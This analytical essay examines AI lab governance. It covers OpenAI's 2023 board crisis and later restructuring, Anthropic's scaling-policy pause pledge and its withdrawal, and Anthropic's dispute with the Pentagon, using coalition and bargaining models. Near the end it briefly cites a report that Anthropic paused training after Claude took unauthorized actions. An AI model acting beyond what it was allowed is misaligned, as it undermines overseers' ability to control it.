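By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, although Microsoft had no formal say. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave one candidate a "strong strong no". GeekWire later identified her from an unredacted copy as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it too risky to let Summers decide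 Altman's future, but Altman accepted the risk. OpenAI announced his return that night. Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

### Goals that members bargain over

James March's *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962) describes companies in a way that fits these events. March treated the firm as an alliance of investors, employees, suppliers, customers and officials who want different things. Each wants something in return for taking part, which may be money or a say over policy. The executive is a broker who looks for terms that keep enough of them in the alliance, and the firm's goals result from the bargaining. The standard economic theory of his time instead gave a firm one goal, usually the owner's profit, and treated everyone else as hired to serve it.

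A coalition's goals don't have to form a consistent ranking. OpenAI's mission was broad enough for safety researchers, product managers and Microsoft to cooperate without agreeing how much growth to give up for safety. In a 2019 email to staff, Altman called the company's factions "tribes". In notes from 2022, Murati wrote that the goal people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft required it before making its next investment. OpenAI pursued the target partly to keep Microsoft in the coalition, though an outside analyst might have taken it as proof that the company maximised revenue.

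Members of a coalition can have power without formal authority because they can threaten to leave. OpenAI's directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. A threat to leave is strongest when the company badly needs the people making it and they would lose little by going. Microsoft's job offer greatly reduced what OpenAI's employees stood to lose. If they had resigned without it, they might have lost their unvested shares and the chance to sell the rest. The offer made staying the riskier choice, especially once hundreds of colleagues had signed the letter threatening to resign, because anyone who stayed could be left at a company that had lost most of its staff.

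The number of signatures is a poor guide to why employees signed. Some were loyal to Altman, some were protecting their shares, and Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The directors had to respond to the threat whatever the signers' motives were.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it would still have had something if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff was not his preferred result, but that losing them to competitors would have been the worst. The directors stood to lose their seats and, if Altman came back on his own terms, any real oversight of him.

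Sutskever had something to lose whether Altman stayed or left. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that his shares were worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, though he said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing them during the crisis. Piedmont Exedra (2026) quotes him calling his reversal "a Hail Mary", a last attempt to keep the company from being destroyed. He may have ranked an OpenAI without Altman first, an OpenAI with Altman second and no OpenAI last. If so, he could have changed sides with the same preferences, because the letter had put his first choice out of reach.

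A board that ordered a pause would have to bargain with many of the same people, but it might have an easier time. It could point to a specific danger, whereas the directors in 2023 gave the public very little explanation. It also would not have to remove a popular leader, and if that leader supported the pause, staff would have less reason to rally against it.

### A pledge that nobody changed their mind about

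A coalition can break a promise even if nobody threatens to leave. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied groups whose members discount the future differently. A discount factor is the share of a benefit's value that remains after each year of waiting, so at a factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

Suppose a laboratory has two members with equal weight, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. They are considering a pause with a payoff of −10 next year and 15 the year after.

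| | Value today | Value next year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient member (0.9) | −9 + 12.15 = +3.15 | −10 + 13.5 = +3.5 |
| Impatient member (0.3) | −3 + 1.35 = −1.65 | −10 + 4.5 = −5.5 |
| Group average | −6 + 6.75 = +0.75 | −10 + 9 = −1 |

The group values the pause at +0.75 today and pledges to carry it out, but next year it values the same pause at −1 and breaks the pledge. In both years the patient member favours the pause and the impatient member opposes it. But the impatient member gives little weight to a cost that is a year away, so the opposition is weak when the group makes the pledge. When the cost arrives, that opposition more than triples, while the patient member's support barely grows.

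With these numbers, the group makes a pledge and then breaks it whenever the patient member has between about 34% and 61% of the weight. Below that range it never makes the pledge, and above it the group keeps the pledge. An outsider who saw only the broken pledge might wrongly conclude that the company had lied or that its leaders had stopped believing in the danger.

Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem is general. If members discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement will be inconsistent over time, unless one member dictates. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because a group without a dictator can prefer a long pause to a short one, a short one to none, and none to a long one.

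The theorem assumes that the group uses the same method every year. In the example, the pledge would survive if the patient member's weight rose to 75% next year, because the group would then value the pause at +1.25. A laboratory could try something similar by handing the decision to a safety committee once a model meets the conditions for a pause. This would work only if the committee kept its power when the rest of the company wanted it back.

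Nobody has measured the discount factors of OpenAI's staff, directors and investors, so the example shows only how such a reversal could happen. The differences are plausible, though, because an employee waiting to sell shares next month has more reason to be impatient than a foundation planning for decades.

### Three directors and one trigger

Suppose everyone on a board is equally patient, and it has promised to pause if a model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. Three directors vote as follows:

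| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director reasons correctly, yet the majority finds that both conditions hold and also votes against the pause those conditions require. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that no voting rule can treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

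The board can escape the dilemma by voting only on the conditions and letting the conclusion follow, which leads to a pause, or by voting only on the conclusion, which doesn't. Two laboratories with the same pledge and evidence, and directors who hold the same opinions, could therefore act differently because of how the chair put the question. A company that wants its pledge to be predictable should say in advance which vote counts. The dilemma could affect any committee that has to decide whether a trigger has been met, but it doesn't explain Altman's dismissal, since that vote was unanimous.

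### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI has restructured since the crisis. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent, and a funding round led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on the deal closing by the end of the year.

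On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and Microsoft 27%, according to The Statesman's *Why OpenAI is losing billions while planning the world’s biggest IPO*. By 2026 those stakes had fallen to about 22.5% and 23.3%. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a minority shareholder to have this kind of oversight.

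The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. It also keeps the Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit and bars the committee's chair from the company's board. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is the strongest measure in the memorandum, which doesn't mention halting training, so it is less clear whether the committee could order a full pause.

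The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the testimony but noted that little is known about when and why the committee acted. A profit-maximiser would also accept a short delay to avoid an embarrassing release, so unless we know what the delays cost, they are weak evidence that the committee changed what OpenAI did. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), but management could have made that decision without the committee.

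The committee's members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They have to rely on employees of the company they oversee. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded one group of those employees, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The company's board answers to investors, but the nine must consider only the mission when a safety question comes up. Whether they would order an expensive pause depends partly on what they count as a safety question.

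The old board could also have ended Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel must now make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 even if the panel does so.

### Contracts that raise the price of a pause

In the 2025 deal, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, estimated that OpenAI's computing commitments would rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, against projected revenue of about $62 billion that year.

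These contracts can make pausing more expensive because a laboratory may have to pay for computing power it doesn't use. Suppose a pause costs a laboratory $10 billion in revenue but means it no longer needs $8 billion of computing power. It loses $2 billion if it can cancel the order, but the full $10 billion if it has to pay anyway, unless demand for its existing models is high enough to use the spare chips. How much OpenAI could cancel or postpone depends on terms that are mostly confidential.

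A company that has ordered computing power on the assumption of rapid growth may need revenue from new models to pay for it. A pause might then threaten the company's solvency, even if a richer one could survive it, and lenders and suppliers would have a reason to oppose the pause. A pause at OpenAI would affect Microsoft as both a shareholder and a supplier. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed Microsoft's capped return on its investment.

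In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (O'Brien, 2026). A public listing would add many owners who can sell at any time, and a falling share price would also hurt employees who hold stock. Still, OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, so commitments on this scale do not rule out every pause.

### Would a profit-maximiser have done the same?

Defenders of the single-player model can reply that it predicted the outcome correctly. OpenAI kept its chief executive, its staff, its main investor and its share sale, as a profit-maximiser would have chosen. On the Saturday, a forecaster could have made a good prediction by ignoring the directors' views and asking only what would preserve the company's value. A forecaster using the coalition account would have needed far more information to reach the same answer.

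But that forecast leaves out the dismissal. Between Thursday and the following Tuesday, OpenAI's technology, its competitors and the danger of AI hardly changed, yet the company removed its leader and then took him back. A single player can make a mistake and correct it when it learns something new. But the directors learned how their own colleagues would react, which a model of the company as a single player can't represent. Sutskever said he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

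The membership of the board mattered too. Sutskever thought the board could not remove Altman while Altman's friends held a majority, so the crisis might never have happened if three directors had kept their seats. And if Anthropic had been able to accept the merger, and enough staff had stayed, two of the leading competitors could have become one company. A model that starts with a fixed list of players cannot represent such a merger.

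Prediction 6, read strictly enough to be testable, fails to explain how OpenAI reached its decision, even though the result was the one a profit-maximiser would have wanted. The prediction allows insiders to matter if they change the external payoffs, and a defender might say that the employees did so by threatening to leave, since their departure would certainly have made OpenAI less valuable. But if the staff's wishes count as an external payoff, almost anything inside a company can, and the prediction no longer rules anything out.

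The two accounts differ more sharply in their predictions about a pause. A model built on profit predicts that OpenAI would resist an expensive pause whatever its researchers thought. The coalition account predicts that the answer depends on who would leave and how easily they could do so. In 2023, the employees who could leave wanted Altman back, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Researchers who threatened to resign unless OpenAI paused would have the same kind of power over the board, but they would also need somewhere to go, and joining a rival that had not paused would make little sense.

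## Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026: promises that insiders must ratify

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised that it would stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It was the first AI company to publish such a policy, and 11 others followed. Anthropic's directors later had to decide what to do about the promise, and on 24 February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause.

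Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework when it announced the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on such frameworks, but that Anthropic had written a separate document to meet its legal duties. The case therefore directly tests Prediction 3, that a laboratory drops an unenforced unilateral pledge when the pledge begins to constrain it.

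The history of the pledge seems to fit a single profit-maximising player, which would have made the promise while it demanded little and withdrawn it before it demanded much. In 2023 the pledge barely constrained Anthropic, because its models were far from the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and it helped the company present itself as more careful than its rivals. By early 2026 the pledge was about to become a severe constraint. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching higher thresholds within two years. Those thresholds called for security that could stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to build it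 in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, includes the people this account leaves out. It describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a national leader bargains both with foreign governments and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. An international deal achieves little unless the domestic groups ratify it, meaning that they give the consent needed to carry it out. Ratification does not require a vote. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failed ratification.

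Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In his account, a faction in each government already wanted what foreign governments were demanding, but could not have won without their pressure. Similarly, safety staff who keep losing the argument for a pause inside their own company might win it once a rival offers to pause too.

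Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of all agreements that the necessary insiders would accept. He also distinguished two kinds of defection. In a voluntary defection, the leader breaks a promise out of self-interest, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In an involuntary defection, the leader means to keep the promise but insiders refuse to carry it out. Single-player models can represent only the voluntary kind.

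Suppose a laboratory's leader is negotiating a joint pause with a rival, and needs the consent of both staff and investors:

| Who must agree | Shortest acceptable pause | Longest acceptable pause |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | 4 weeks | No limit |
| Staff | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Investors | 0 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Investors, after new debts for computing power | 0 weeks | 3 weeks |

Staff and investors would both accept a pause of 2 to 6 weeks. The rival will not reciprocate a pause of less than 4 weeks, so the win-set runs from 4 to 6 weeks. The leader sincerely promises 4 weeks. Before the pause begins, the laboratory borrows heavily to buy computing power, and investors, who now need the revenue, cut their limit to 3 weeks. The win-set is now empty and the promise fails, although the leader, the staff and the rival have not changed their preferences.

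The staff's limit of 12 weeks does not affect the outcome in this example. A forecaster who surveyed the staff and found that most would support a 12-week pause would have learned nothing useful about whether a 4-week pause would happen.

A narrow win-set can also help a negotiator, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose the leader wants the shortest possible pause and the rival wants the longest. If the leader's investors will accept up to 6 weeks, the rival can hold out for 6. If they will accept only 4, the leader can truthfully say that the company won't deliver more, and a rival who prefers 4 weeks to nothing will agree. If they will accept only 3, there is no deal. Leaders therefore have a reason to understate how long a pause their insiders will accept, and a rival who can't check has to guess whether the constraint is real.

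Anthropic made its pledge alone, so the terms didn't have to meet any rival's minimum. But it promised to stop until its safeguards were good enough, however long that took. Insiders who would tolerate a pause of a few weeks might never have agreed to one that lasted years, and in 2023 Anthropic didn't have to find out whether they would.

### From an escape clause to a conditional pledge

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards required for them, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was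 likely and imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, contained a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's promise therefore depended on how careful its competitors were. The main text sounded as firm as before, and the May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

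Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. For a model that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promised to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse, while security against well-resourced attackers became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models were and why it was carrying on.

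The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers most of the revisions:

| Version | Date | Changes that bear on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for careless competitors; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
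| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review of Risk Reports and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised |
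| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Reports |

Some promises to delay survived in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model capable of dramatically speeding up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in the situation between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the one race modellers worry about most. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions and didn't claim that it would solve the coordination problem.

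Anthropic had thus replaced a pledge that had an escape clause with a conditional one. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy it started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would lead to the same behaviour if every laboratory knew exactly what the others were doing. But laboratories know little about one another's safeguards, and when Anthropic is unsure, the new rule favours carrying on, whereas the old one favoured stopping.

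Anthropic has more or less written Prediction 1 into its own policy, since it promises to delay as the leader only while it believes its lead is significant. Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a longer lead allows more caution, follows the same logic. The policy shows that Anthropic's leaders reasoned like the player in a race model, but not that a shrinking lead made them drop the pledge. The company gave no measure of its lead in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and it conceded that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. A general fear of competition would explain that view as well as a close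 race would. A proper test of Prediction 1 would require knowing whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge with a longer lead.

### A year of discussion

Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could not veto the change. Staff and investors had no formal part in the process.

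Many more people were involved informally. Karnofsky had advised Anthropic on the policy since about a year after its adoption. He joined full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite that February. According to TIME, executives discussed it for nearly a year, and the board approved it unanimously. Karnofsky circulated previews, answered many worried questions about how outsiders would take the change, and described a fair amount of internal argument over whether the Roadmap would push people as hard as the old commitments had. When critics asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could revise it at any time, he answered that this was nothing like his experience, because he considered the change urgent and wished it had gone much faster.

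That year is the best evidence that the company's internal workings mattered. A single player that had concluded its promise was a mistake would have withdrawn it promptly or waited for the moment that suited it best. Karnofsky reached his conclusion in early 2025 and then had to persuade others. The delay may also have had more routine causes, such as drafting the first Risk Report and Roadmap, which Anthropic released with the new policy. Karnofsky is also not a neutral source, because he led the change he is defending and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

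Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, gave TIME a reason consistent with race models. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which reproduces part of the article, quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky emphasised flaws in the policy's design more. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look deluded and help its competitors, some of whom would treat it as an opportunity, to recruit and raise money. He also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so falling behind could make a general slowdown less likely. He did not permanently rule out a unilateral pause, and had written a private document on the circumstances that might call for one, but he did not trust himself to turn them into a binding rule.

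Some employees had described the policy to outsiders in much stronger terms. One critic wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not follow the Sirens. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, though he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them.

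If staff joined Anthropic because of the pledge, they both received the promise and would have to carry it out. In Putnam's model these are separate groups, with foreigners receiving the promise and insiders ratifying it. An employee who felt betrayed could protest or leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to in 2023, but no comparable revolt became public at Anthropic. Unlike a legislature's vote, the lack of a public revolt doesn't show whether staff agreed, disagreed but had too much to lose, or had never expected the company to pause.

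### The cost of declaring a threshold

The strongest argument for dropping the pledge was that it discouraged honesty about risk. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have obliged Anthropic to add very expensive safeguards or stop, so the company had more reason to overlook the danger as its models became more dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the requirements were harming the company's risk assessment and its ability to plan. Staff would always have had to argue either that a model fell below the threshold or that the safeguards were sufficient, because admitting otherwise would have had dire consequences for the company.

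A single-player model can explain why a laboratory might hide a danger from the public, but not why it would hide the danger from itself, since a single player needs accurate beliefs to choose well. In a company, the people who assess an AI model's dangers may know that their answer could halt their colleagues' work for years. If the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is, they can lean towards the convenient answer without lying. The chief executive then bases the decision on a biased report. Race models take each laboratory's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as given, but the pledge itself may have lowered that estimate.

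The AI research threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic defined in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would then mean a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November,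 in a filing for its planned public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and had not concluded that any current model crossed the threshold.

The declaration fits the argument that people admit danger more readily when the admission has fewer consequences for them. Anthropic gave up the pledge in February and declared the threshold less than nine months later, on evidence that it could easily have called inconclusive. But its research had also sped up in the meantime, and a company about to sell shares can be sued for omitting important information. The announcement was also not prominent, as Zinner found no separate notice of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. And METR's figure of 1.97 is so close to 2 that the August report may reflect the same reluctance to admit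 danger even under the new rules, which still attach some duties to the threshold, including outside review of heavily redacted reports.

The November filing also gives an idea of what the old pledge would have required. Before February, Anthropic set the higher of its two AI research thresholds at two years of progress in one, and this was one of the thresholds that Karnofsky associated with security against states. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice, so the November finding might not have counted under the old rules, and the competitor clause might have excused the company anyway. Still, the pledge could have begun to constrain Anthropic within a year of its withdrawal, which is close to what Prediction 3 implies for a player that looks ahead.

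### Whether to keep a promise nobody believes

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, falling behind its competitors and, in its own view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a pledge the company would not keep.

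Critics mainly object that the pledge gave Anthropic more to lose by carrying on. A company that releases a dangerous model after promising to pause can expect public anger and perhaps regulation. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release will attract much less attention. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have hurt Anthropic's own interests. Critics also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the withdrawal without the added transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly chooses what to redact.

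They also think Anthropic could have promised more without risking its position, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of highly capable models. These suggestions weaken Anthropic's defence somewhat, because a collective action problem explains why a company might refuse to pause alone for years, but not why it would avoid promises that would hardly slow it down.

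How much was lost with the old policy depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused under it. Williams and Freund already doubted it, and Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If they are right, the pledge had little value as a forecast of a pause. Karnofsky does credit it with getting many departments to cooperate on safeguards against people who try to trick the models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Those safeguards required changes to production systems, occasionally blocked legitimate customers, and took time from people with other priorities. He doubts the company would have managed this without the policy.

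This earlier episode counts against a crude version of Prediction 3. The pledge first began to bind in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from its newest models was low enough, so it switched on the stronger safeguards. That month it also made compliance somewhat easier by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. But more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and it kept the safeguards on. A company that dropped every unenforced promise as soon as it became burdensome would have dropped this one in 2025. Anthropic kept the part it could sustain and withdrew the part that might have stopped the business. Prediction 3 fits this episode much better if "begins to bind" means that keeping the promise would threaten the company's competitive position.

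### Defection or withdrawal

An involuntary defection would require a leader who wanted to keep the pledge and insiders who refused to carry it out, and nothing on the public record points to either. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive had to propose the change. The board approved it unanimously, and the executives who explained it in public defended it on its merits. Anthropic's security staff could not have built protection against states in time, but the company could still have kept the pledge by pausing, which its leaders judged to be a bad idea.

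Investors may still have influenced the decision without saying anything. An executive who expects them to refuse a long pause has no reason to propose one, so the record would contain no refusal. Anthropic did take on obligations that would make a long pause harder. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. These commitments resemble the new debt in the example above, but they don't show what investors would have tolerated in February or whether anyone asked them.

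Calling the change a voluntary defection is more accurate, though "defection" suggests that Anthropic broke a rule while others relied on it. Anthropic followed its amendment procedure, published the new text and gave its reasons. It had not declared that a model had crossed a threshold and then carried on without the safeguards. The change was not a renegotiation either, because the people who had relied on the promise had no say in it. The nearest equivalent in diplomacy is withdrawal from a treaty. In December 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later, as the treaty allowed. Anthropic's policy had no notice period. The company only had to publish a new version by the day it took effect, and version 3.0 took effect on the day it was announced.

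Treaties are also a poor guide to a company's promises because a company may not hold a ratification vote. When a legislature votes on a treaty, outsiders learn roughly how large the win-set is and who is near its edge. Anthropic's staff and investors never voted on the pledge in 2023 or 2026. Putnam's definition of ratification is broad enough to cover this case, because it counts refusing to cooperate as refusing to ratify. But that breadth makes the theory hard to test, since an analyst can see a refusal only when it happens and can always claim afterwards that silent consent was necessary. The theory makes a firm prediction only if the analyst works out beforehand who could stop a pause and how long a pause they would accept.

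Anthropic's behaviour after February suggests that the length of a pause matters a lot. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has made no commitment to do so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had temporarily halted some training and some cybersecurity tests. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause affecting its next model, and its shares rose. Anthropic had refused to be bound to an open-ended pause but was willing to make short ones. One would expect this if its insiders would accept a pause of weeks but not years, although a profit-maximiser might also prefer short pauses.

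Anthropic may soon make a new promise. In a roadmap of 19 October, it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will pace itself only along with the rest of the industry, which would make any such promise conditional. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose withdrawing the promise and the board could agree the same day. If Anthropic wanted outsiders to rely on this promise more than on the last one, it could require a notice period or give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over any weakening. Either would make it harder for the company's leaders to drop the promise just as it became expensive to keep.

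## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026: ideology as a payoff

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift its remaining limits on military use of Claude, its AI model, and threatened severe penalties if it refused. Two days later Amodei refused in public. No outsider was making Anthropic keep those limits, yet it kept them in the same week that it gave up another expensive promise.

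A single-player model can explain both decisions if a reputation for principle is worth money. Anthropic competes for business customers who want a supplier they can trust, and for researchers, many of whom dislike military work. On this account, it risked a contract worth at most $200 million to impress these much larger groups, and expected the courts to block anything worse. The pause pledge also earned goodwill, but that goodwill was worth far less than a pause of several years would have cost.

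### The demand and the penalties

The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban was purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

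In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. At the February meeting, Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic missed it, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

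Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each refusal. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them reliable.

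On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

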